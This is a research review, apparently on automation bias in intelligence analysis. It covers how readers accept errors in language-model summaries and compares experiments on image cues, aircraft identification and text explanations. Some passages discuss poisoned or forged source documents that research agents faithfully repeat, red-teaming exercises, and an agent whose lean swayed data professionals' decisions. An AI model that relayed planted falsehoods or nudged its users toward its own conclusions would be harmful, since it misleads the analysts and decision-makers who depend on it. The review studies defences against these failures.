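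More than 20 studies list hallucination, in which a model makes things up, as a concern. Only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system, and found it was 4%. The system also failed to complete 11% of its tasks. Other researchers can't repeat the test because the system used a private, curated collection of documents.

A low hallucination rate would offer little protection against a false document. Hallucination tests check whether the sources support the statements in a summary, and a forged source does support the false statements taken from it. A summary that repeated the forgery word for word and cited it correctly could get a perfect score.

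Misleading material can also enter the source documents without an adversary. Palmieri and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.96 million tweets from 48 communities of open-source investigators, which found misinformation in 9% of the tweets. If that rate applied to an agency's collection, a system that read 50 posts would read four or five misleading ones on average. None of the AI agents in the review was tested on material like this, because their developers used only sources they assumed to be genuine.

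The review also found that researchers have studied collecting and analysing information much more than verifying it, reporting it, passing it on or using it to support decisions. The reviewers nevertheless recommend that models help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decisions. This is sensible, since there is no good evidence that models verify sources better than analysts do. But it makes analysts the main defence against false documents, and hardly anyone has tested how well they do this when they have a model's summary. Two of the human evaluations that the review cites had ten participants each. One was Ranade and colleagues' test, and in the other, experienced security professionals rated their familiarity with language models at a median of 2 out of 5.

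*A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of 123 papers on cyber threat intelligence, finds plenty of research on collecting threat data and using finished intelligence, but little on producing and sharing the reports. It also tests three models on part of that work. They produced far fewer false indicators (traces of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server) than older rule-based software, but found only a quarter to a third of the indicators they should have. An analyst who relied on them for that task would risk omission errors more than commission errors.

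### How to measure the last step

Existing results can't be reliably combined to estimate how often one false document would mislead readers. In Si and colleagues' experiment, readers who had both a wrong explanation and source passages agreed with the explanation 57% of the time. Multiplying this by the 54.7% for research agents gives about 31%, but the wrong explanations in that experiment were GPT-3.5's own mistakes, which the Wikipedia passages could expose. Someone who checks a planted claim may instead find a source that confirms it, so the rate could be higher. It could also be lower for professional analysts, who have other sources and training in deception.

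A better method would be to give analysts the reports that the research agents produced, some with a false conclusion and some without, and let them search the same documents as the agents. This would test readers on false claims that the earlier steps had failed to remove, which avoids the underestimate in the example of crude and polished documents. Much of the material already exists, because Zhu and colleagues have released their code and false documents.

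The experiment would also need a control group that searched the same documents without a model, because false documents also mislead people who read them directly. If the model's users repeated a false claim in 9% of cases and the control group did so in 12%, the model would have made the agency slightly less vulnerable to the deception. It might do that by finding contrary evidence that a person using keyword search would miss.

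Cost may be one reason researchers rarely test the whole path. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 12%, they would need about 1,600 analysts in each group, if each did one task. Starting from contaminated summaries would be much cheaper, because detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 35% would take about 170 in each group. That is still several times as many as took part in the deepCOM trial, though each analyst could do more than one task.

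### BENGAL and the Pentagon's exercise

Two US government projects have looked for weaknesses in language models, but the public accounts of both describe tests of the models rather than of the people who read their output.

IARPA announced BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) in late 2023, according to MeriTalk. IARPA's *BENGAL* page describes it as a two-year effort beginning in 2026, with research teams from IBM and four American universities. Los Alamos National Laboratory is the testing partner. The teams may work on hallucinations, leaks of sensitive information or poisoned sources.

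IARPA wants software that can handle poisoned sources by assessing a source's quality, inferring its intentions and extracting reliable information from biased or incomplete material. IARPA has published no results so far. Even if the software works well, it will give analysts another draft judgment to accept or reject. An analyst who accepts a mistaken judgment about a source could repeat a forgery or ignore a true warning.

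The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence on a red-teaming exercise, in which participants try to make a system fail. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts used fictional cases to test three unnamed language models on summarizing clinical notes and on giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics.

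That is about four findings per participant, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many outputs they examined. The count also doesn't measure how many errors they would accept at work, because they were looking for faults, whereas a doctor reading a summary between appointments mostly wants to know about the patient. DefenseScoop doesn't mention any test in which participants unknowingly received faulty summaries, or any false material planted in the records.

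The military health system has since adopted AI software that records appointments and drafts the clinical notes. It introduced the software at its hospitals and clinics worldwide after a six-week limited release in late 2025, which the agency calls a success, according to the Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026). A clinician checking one of these drafts was in the room for the conversation, an advantage an intelligence analyst usually lacks. Someone checking a summary of old records, which is what the models produced in the Pentagon's exercise, is closer to the analyst's situation because they may know nothing about the patient except what is in the file.

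## How do these results differ from findings on image cueing?

Military laboratories were measuring how people respond to machine errors long before language models existed. Much of that work used image cues, such as an arrow pointing to a tank or a label marking an aircraft as hostile. These experiments have clear right answers, and some tested soldiers or cadets. Their error rates still don't apply to text, because checking a mark on a picture is a different task from checking a paragraph.

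### How a correct cue can hide a bigger threat

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had eight Army personnel and eight civilians from the University of Illinois search for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a small room. Participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. For the tanks and half of the mines, the display showed an arrow pointing toward the target.

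The terrain sometimes also contained a nuclear device, which the display never marked. The researchers told participants to report it ahead of anything else and made it stand out from the background more than the other targets did.

The arrow helped participants find the targets it pointed to, but it also made them more likely to miss the nuclear device. The arrow pointed to a real target, so an accurate cue had led to an omission error. In the invented case of the armoured brigade, an analyst could make the same error by reading an accurate summary about the flatcars and never opening the report on the fuel depot.

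The task's rules may have added to the effect. Participants reported only one object per trial, so someone who followed the arrow to a tank could finish without searching the rest of the terrain. They were also more likely to miss the device because it was rare. The researchers paired the device with a marked target in some trials and an unmarked target in others to separate the effect of the arrow from that of rarity.

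In a later experiment, reported in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, using cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. The less reliable cues gave less help with the targets they marked, but they drew less attention away from unexpected ones. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports the same pattern but probably covers some of the same experiments.

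In the 1998 experiment, participants also found the nuclear device more often when the display placed its symbols over the terrain than when it kept them at a fixed spot on the screen. The equivalent for text might be to highlight a passage in the original report instead of quoting it on a separate page. Readers would then at least see the next sentence, in which the railway clerk admits to repeating hearsay.

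### Detectors that are sometimes wrong

To study commission errors, researchers need cues that are sometimes false. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, for three-quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. Before answering whether a soldier was there, the students saw the output of a "contrast detector", either "present" or "absent". The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew the rate for their group.

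The students' error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right. The rate is an estimate, based on signal detection theory, of how often a student would rate an empty slide as more likely to contain a soldier than a slide that had one, rather than a simple share of wrong answers. Guessing would give 50%. Copying the detector every time would give 100% on the slides it got wrong, so the students were far from always copying it.

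Dzindolet and colleagues take the gap between 27% and 13% as a sign of overreliance, but anyone who gives the detector any weight will make more errors when it is wrong. It is sensible for a student who glimpses a slide and sees nothing to follow a detector that is right 90% of the time. The detector's reliability apparently made no difference, which is better evidence of overreliance, since a detector that is right only 60% of the time deserves much less weight. In the 2001 experiment on unmanned aircraft, by contrast, reliability did matter. The results may differ because the students learned the detector's reliability early on and received no regular reminders, as Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge.

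In related experiments, students answered first and saw the detector's verdict afterwards. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count in ten random trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. This underreliance suggests that people treat a machine's answer differently once they have committed to their own. But choosing which answers to be paid for is also a different decision from judging a slide, so answering first may not explain the whole reversal.

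*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), included the unaided comparison that the camouflage experiment lacked. Twelve volunteers at a US Air Force base, none with operational experience of radar, looked for a missile launcher in 180 radar images. They saw each image once with four boxes marking possible targets and once without boxes. In a third of the images, all four boxes were in the wrong place.

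| Background | Correct without boxes | Correct with boxes | Confidence without boxes (1–6) | Confidence with boxes (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% | 94% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Edge of a wood | 80% | 83% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Bushes and scattered pines | 63% | 62% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| All images | 79% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

On average, the boxes seem to have made no difference to accuracy, but participants did worse with four false boxes than with none, and they did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles. The boxes raised confidence, most of all among the bushes and pines, where participants made the most mistakes and the boxes didn't reduce them.

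### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each. The five easier pictures showed enough to work out the answer, while the five harder ones completely hid one of the features.

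Participants gave an answer, then usually received advice and could change their minds, though some trials offered neither advice nor a chance to revise. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

The comparison with a human analyst matters because if people follow wrong advice from a person as often as from an algorithm, they have a general tendency to take advice, with no added bias toward machines. Participants switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI.

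Horowitz and Kahn also found that the predicted probability of switching after AI advice rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. They interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know a little about AI and overestimate their understanding. But switching includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate isn't necessarily worse. The fall is also based on relatively few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

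Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, the predicted probability of switching to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the survey group (15.0–21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI.

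The same paper gives figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. These are lower mainly because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and exposure to AI made them more careful, but say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public sample got 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick to a first answer. Adjusting for practice scores removes some of this difference, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

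Neither percentage has a control rate, because participants without advice could not revise their answers. Many of them might have changed a right answer to a wrong one if they had been given a second look. The paper's summary statistics show that cadets changed their answers in 14% of trials with advice and the public in 23%, but its text gives switching rates of 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. If the lower figures count only changes toward the advice, participants moved away from it about as often, and many of the changes were probably guesses.

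The comparison with human advice also weakens the case that these errors come specifically from trust in machines. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. The adviser's description mattered more to the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. But these rates combine good and bad advice, and Kahn and colleagues don't report how often participants followed wrong advice from a human.

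They do report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. These rates may overstate underreliance, because the number of trials suggests that they include cases where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were already right and kept their answer seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

### What changes when the cue is a paragraph

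An aircraft label makes one claim, but a paragraph makes many, so a low acceptance rate per claim can still leave many finished reports with an error in them. Suppose a draft contains five false claims and the analyst has an 8.3% chance of accepting each, independently of the others:

*Chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − 0.083)⁵ = 35%*

At 18.2% per claim, the chance would be 63%.

The tasks also differ in whether people can check the machine's answer. In the camouflage experiment, each slide disappeared after three-quarters of a second, so the students could not look again. Their errors therefore show how they combined a glimpse with the machine's answer, which is a reasonable thing to do. A reader with source documents can go back to them, but this takes minutes and the reader may decide not to bother. Experiments with text and sources are therefore a better test of automation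 bias, although Si and colleagues' results suggest that having the sources on screen is not enough to protect readers.

Omissions are probably harder to notice in text. Participants in the 1998 experiment knew what the nuclear device looked like and could see it by turning their heads. An analyst who has read only a summary that omits the intercepted call from the fuel depot doesn't know the call exists, and will find it only if they suspect something is missing. But analysts can search a collection by keyword, and they aren't told to stop after one finding.

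More accurate models could make analysts less likely to notice what a summary omits. In the 2001 experiment, people noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that similarly found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst whose summaries are almost always correct would have less reason to open the documents and check for omissions. The text experiments have not tested this.

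Probably the most important difference is that prose can include an argument. Someone who has noticed the shape of an aircraft's tail can weigh that observation against the label "friendly", because the label gives no reason to discount what they saw. A paragraph can include such a reason. Readers can also adopt its reasoning as their own, as most participants did in Anthropic's trial with data professionals. An analyst who repeats the label "friendly" will probably remember that it came from the machine, but may not remember where an argument came from.

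Explanations also affected trust in the older work with images. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that students who saw a camouflage detector make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might err restored some of their trust and increased their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted. That explanation was about the detector in general, whereas a language model can give a new explanation with every answer.

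Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people were more confident in a model's answers when its explanations were longer, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Boxes on radar images also raised confidence without raising overall accuracy. But a model's explanation, unlike a box, can become more persuasive by getting longer, even if the added sentences contain no evidence. The finding about length concerns confidence, so it doesn't establish how many more errors people would copy into a report.

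### Why 8%, 18% and 86% can't be ranked

The percentages for the cadets, the public and the data professionals measure different things, so comparing them does not show that text is five to ten times as dangerous as an image cue.

| Result | Participants | What it counts | Expected if the advice had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 236 West Point cadets | Switches to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice on easier pictures | Unknown |
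| 18.2% | 702 young adults in nine countries | The same | Unknown |
| 86% | 50 data professionals | Analytical decisions that matched the agent's lean | 50% |

A participant who switched to the wrong answer about whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile made a mistake, but a data professional who agreed with the agent did not, because both of the methods they chose between were defensible.

The 60% switching rate in Anthropic's trial is more comparable to the aircraft results, because it counts people who took a position and then gave it up when the agent disagreed. But it includes only cases of disagreement, while the aircraft percentages also include trials in which a participant's first answer was already wrong and the wrong advice agreed with it. Leaving those trials out would raise both aircraft figures. If first answers were about as accurate as the practice answers, the rate would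 rise from 8.3% to about 11% for the cadets (8.3 ÷ 0.77) and from 18.2% to about 35% for the public (18.2 ÷ 0.52).

Kahn and colleagues could use their data to calculate a figure in the same units as the 72-point effect in Anthropic's trial, which would make the two results more comparable. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, they could treat it as a lean and compare how often participants' final answer was "enemy" when the advice was "enemy" and when it was "friendly".

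Even then, the two results would come from different situations. The aircraft advice was one sentence that came after participants had committed to an answer, while the agent worked with people for about an hour and usually gave its view first. Participants had seconds to look at an aircraft, but could examine the farming data repeatedly. The cadets and the data professionals also had different skills. Any of these differences could explain the gap, whether or not prose has an effect.

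### A fair comparison of marks and prose

To isolate the effect of prose, researchers would have to give the same people the same scenario and the same errors, and change only the form of the aid. Suppose participants look at satellite pictures of rail yards, each with two short written reports, and decide whether tanks are on the flatcars. They could receive the machine's answer in one of these forms:

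- **No aid:** the picture and the reports only.
- **Mark:** a box on the picture with the label "tank".
- **Sentence:** "There is a tank on the third flatcar."
- **Argument:** the same sentence, followed by reasons based on the vehicle's shape and the written reports.

Each participant would judge 20 yards with each form of aid, in random order, and each form would be wrong about four of its 20. Different participants would see the same yard with different forms of aid, so that a difficult picture couldn't make one form look worse than another. The aid would appear before participants answered, as a summary usually does, and the picture and reports would stay on screen.

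Including the sentence separates the effect of putting a claim into words from the effect of giving reasons for it. If people accepted errors equally often from the mark and the sentence but more often from the argument, the reasons would explain the increase. If the sentence misled more people than the mark, putting the claim into words would be enough to increase acceptance. If all three forms had similar acceptance rates, the high rates in some text experiments would probably be due to harder tasks or less able participants. The answers given without any aid would provide the control rate that the aircraft experiments lack.

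Some of the yards could also contain a missile launcher that participants are told to report first but that the aid never mentions. This would repeat the test with the nuclear device and show whether a paragraph about tanks distracts people more than a box drawn around a tank. Logging how often participants enlarged the picture or reopened the reports would show whether they looked for contrary evidence.

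The experiment would need about 290 judgments of wrong advice in each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 20% and 30%. At four per participant, that is about 75 people, and probably somewhat more because each person's judgments are related. Working imagery analysts would be the best participants, though a first version could use cadets.

A second task could use the earlier choice between photographing the rail yard and the fuel depot, which has no right answer. The option the machine recommends would again be assigned at random. Half of the participants would see that option highlighted on a map, and half would read a paragraph arguing for it. The difference between the two effects would show how much the argument adds, which neither the aircraft experiments nor Anthropic's trial can establish.

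## What makes readers catch more errors, and what does it cost them?

An agency that wants analysts to catch more of a model's errors can make them stop and think before they accept its text, or make the evidence behind the text easier to check. Researchers have tried both, mostly on paid online participants. Either approach can also lead people to reject correct statements, so researchers need to test both approaches on correct output as well as errors.

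### Prompts that make people stop and think

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 online participants in Britain and the United States review a model's work on five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw the model's four-to-six-step plan and a draft that followed it, then wrote feedback on any problems they found.

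Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the one for reorganizing council minutes was missing an essential step, and the one for summarizing a news article had irrelevant steps. The plans for the other two tasks, a library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted errors.

Before giving feedback, one group had to choose one of the model's proposed steps and identify the assumptions behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Intelligence analysts learn similar exercises, such as the "key assumptions check" and "what if" analysis, to test their own reasoning.

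In this experiment, overreliance means accepting flawed work and underreliance means rejecting sound work. The four groups form six pairs to compare on each measure. Some pairs will differ by chance, so the researchers corrected their p-values for the number of comparisons.

| Measure | Best group | Worst group | Differences that survived correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions against what-if (p = 0.008) |
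| Underreliance | Assumptions | Control | None |
| Overall accuracy | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions against what-if (p = 0.04) |

Overreliance appears to have been roughly 15 to 20 percentage points lower with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt. This is an estimate from the test results, because the paper shows the rates only in charts.

Neither prompt did significantly better than no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the what-if prompt may instead have increased it. With 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group, the experiment was also too small to settle the matter. It had a good chance of detecting a difference in overreliance of about 16 points, but could easily have missed one of 10. All the groups could earn a bonus for good feedback, so even the control group had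 a reason to look for faults.

An appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks reports accuracy of 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% in the control group and 58% with the what-if prompt, the reverse of the order in the main text. The appendix also has people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, again contrary to the main text, so the researchers probably swapped the labels for right and wrong answers. If so, these are error rates, and accuracy was 19 points higher with the assumptions prompt than in the control group. But the appendix gives p-values of both 0.002 and 0.33 for that comparison, so the researchers need to recheck it.

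Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although doing both did not measurably improve their accuracy. In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts often led them to return to source material they had skipped, which is encouraging because not consulting the evidence is the weak form of automation bias. One person noticed that the plan assumed access to information the task had not provided. In earlier experiments that Ghosh and colleagues cite, forced reflection did reduce overreliance on simpler recommendations, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

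### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding reasons or sources to a machine's answer. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw one reply from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

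| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But when there was an explanation, adding links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 6 points.

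The high acceptance rates don't measure automation bias, because most participants would probably have favoured the wrong answer even without Theta. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and the main experiment had no unaided group to show how often participants would have favoured the wrong answer on their own.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask Theta a follow-up question. When a wrong answer had no explanation or links, 65% wrote a question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it had an explanation.

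Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One listed skin as having a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% when it didn't. With only three such questions, they may just have been easier. Still, the result fits Si and colleagues' finding that readers often caught GPT-3.5's errors by spotting a contradiction.

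### A real source under a wrong answer

A link helps a reader catch an error only if the reader opens it, the page contains evidence against the claim, and the reader notices the conflict. In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and offered links, people opened one about 25% of the time.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link were right more often than the others, but most still got the answer wrong. They answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for participants who had links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people opened links.

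One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In the wrong version of its response, Theta answered yes and gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Two-thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, so these figures contradict the answer. When links were switched on, the response also included links to real pages on the subject. Kim and colleagues found that the information in their experiment's links was usually accurate, so a reader who opened one would probably have found population figures that contradicted the "yes".

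The same thing could happen in the invented case of the armoured brigade. A model could write that the railway will carry the brigade's tanks north, and link the sentence to the clerk's report, which doesn't mention tanks. The link may make an analyst who doesn't open it more confident in the sentence, even though the report doesn't support it. In the experiment, adding links to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

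Links are also less useful for checking draft judgments. A reader can confirm from the clerk's report that the railway has set aside flatcars, but no document can show that the brigade will move. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article on the US Army War College's website, similarly argues that in military decision support, checks on where data came from help least when the output is a prediction or an assessment of the enemy's intent.

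Asking the model to check itself helped little. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then answered them again using follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Proposals from intelligence writers

In June 2026 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published recommendations that analysts who use generative AI mark what it contributed, describe the prompts, and use several models so that reliance on one doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. The recommendations for agencies were to require devil's advocacy and other forms of dissent, train analysts in AI's limits, and keep audit logs to trace mistakes. None of the experiments covered here tested these measures on working intelligence analysts, though some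 came close.

Marking AI contributions may not be enough to make readers more careful. In the nearest test, the aircraft experiment, West Point cadets switched their answers about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one. Analysts also have to know what to mark, and few of the data professionals in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

**Devil's advocacy.** Si and colleagues tested an automated version by giving readers explanations for both sides. These readers caught more of GPT-3.5's errors than readers given a single explanation, but did worse when the model was right. If readers reacted the same way to other models, seeing both sides would improve overall accuracy only when the model was wrong more than 40% of the time. A human devil's advocate who knows the subject might do better.

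**Using several models** helps if they make different mistakes. If three models each misread the clerk's report 10% of the time, independently of one another, an analyst who goes with the majority would be misled 2.8% of the time. But if the report is a forgery, all three could accurately summarize the same false claims, and the analyst might reasonably take their agreement as confirmation. None of the experiments gave readers several models' accounts of the same evidence and counted the errors the readers accepted.

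**Training.** Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts need a conceptual grasp of AI tools more than the skills to build them. They should be able to ask which questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the problem at hand, and what its output represents. Ellison also warns that people examine output less carefully when it matches their expectations. The argument is sensible, but it rests on policy reports and articles rather than an experiment. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little background in AI changed their answers after AI advice more often than people with the least, which gives some reason for caution. That doesn't prove that a short course would do harm, since the survey didn't train anyone and some of those changes were improvements. An agency could test this by training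 a randomly chosen half of a group and planting errors in everyone's summaries.

Audit logs help an agency find where an error came from, and they might also prevent errors if analysts check more carefully when they expect someone to review the logs. In Kim and colleagues' smaller study, where participants thought aloud on a recorded video call, they checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT supplied them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. But many participants on the calls had asked for the sources themselves, so being watched may explain only part of the gap.

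The same journal carried two essays on how analysts should work with digital tools. Martin argues that intelligence is a form of delegation. If so, analysts who use a model delegate some of the work again and have to decide which parts. In the deepCOM experiment, the tool's benefit was clearest on short factual questions, which suggests handing those over first, but the experiment didn't compare different ways of dividing the work.

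In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that software that rewards speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, usually without causing an immediate error. Edmondson wants analysts to make their "posture choice" explicit, which seems to mean deciding openly when to work fast and when to slow down. None of the experiments tested this. The nearest evidence is the study of financial analysts, whose forecasts became less accurate mainly when they were busy, but the study did not assign their workloads at random.

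### When more checking means more mistakes

In this invented example, analysts review 1,000 statements from a model. With normal reading, they accept 60% of the wrong statements and reject 2% of the right ones. A new rule makes them more suspicious, so they accept 30% of the wrong statements and reject 6% of the right ones.

| Wrong statements out of 1,000 | Reading | Wrong statements accepted | Right statements rejected | Total mistakes |
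|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Normal | 120 | 16 | 136 |
| 200 | Suspicious | 60 | 48 | 108 |
| 50 | Normal | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 50 | Suspicious | 15 | 57 | 72 |

The rule halves the number of accepted errors in both cases. With the less accurate model, it also reduces total mistakes. With the more accurate one, it increases them by nearly half, because there are so many more right statements to reject. The rule improves total accuracy only if:

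*Share of statements that are wrong × increase in the share of errors caught > share that are right × increase in the share of right statements rejected*

Here the increases are 30 points and 4 points, so the rule helps only if the model is wrong more than about 12% of the time. The rule can therefore become harmful as models improve.

Kim and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Participants who saw only links caught more of Theta's errors than those who also saw an explanation, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Because Theta was right half the time, overall accuracy was about the same, at 52.6% with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 71% with links alone and 77% with both.

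Total accuracy counts every mistake equally, which an intelligence service might not want to do. With the more accurate model in the table, the suspicious analysts accept 15 fewer errors but reject 38 more correct statements. Their suspicion reduces overall harm only if accepting an error is more than about two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a correct statement, which is often but not always true. For example, if the flatcars are for the brigade's tanks, an analyst who strikes out the sentence saying so leaves the minister without a warning.

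Checking the evidence doesn't have to make readers reject more correct claims. When Theta was right, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had links but didn't open them. A source can confirm a true sentence as well as expose a false one, whereas general suspicion makes readers doubt both.

Participants who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on a question, about a minute longer than those who didn't. At that rate, checking 100 statements would take an extra hour and three-quarters. If five of the statements were wrong, and opening links fully explained those participants' better answers, the extra checking would catch less than one additional error and keep six or seven true statements from being rejected.

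Banning the model would let an agency avoid these drawbacks and the model's errors, but it would lose gains like those the soldiers made with deepCOM. A less burdensome policy is to check only the statements on which the conclusion depends. In the brigade case, the analyst would open the clerk's report before writing "likely". The analyst would still need to search the collection separately for contrary evidence, because a summary that omits the fuel depot has no link to the intercepted call.
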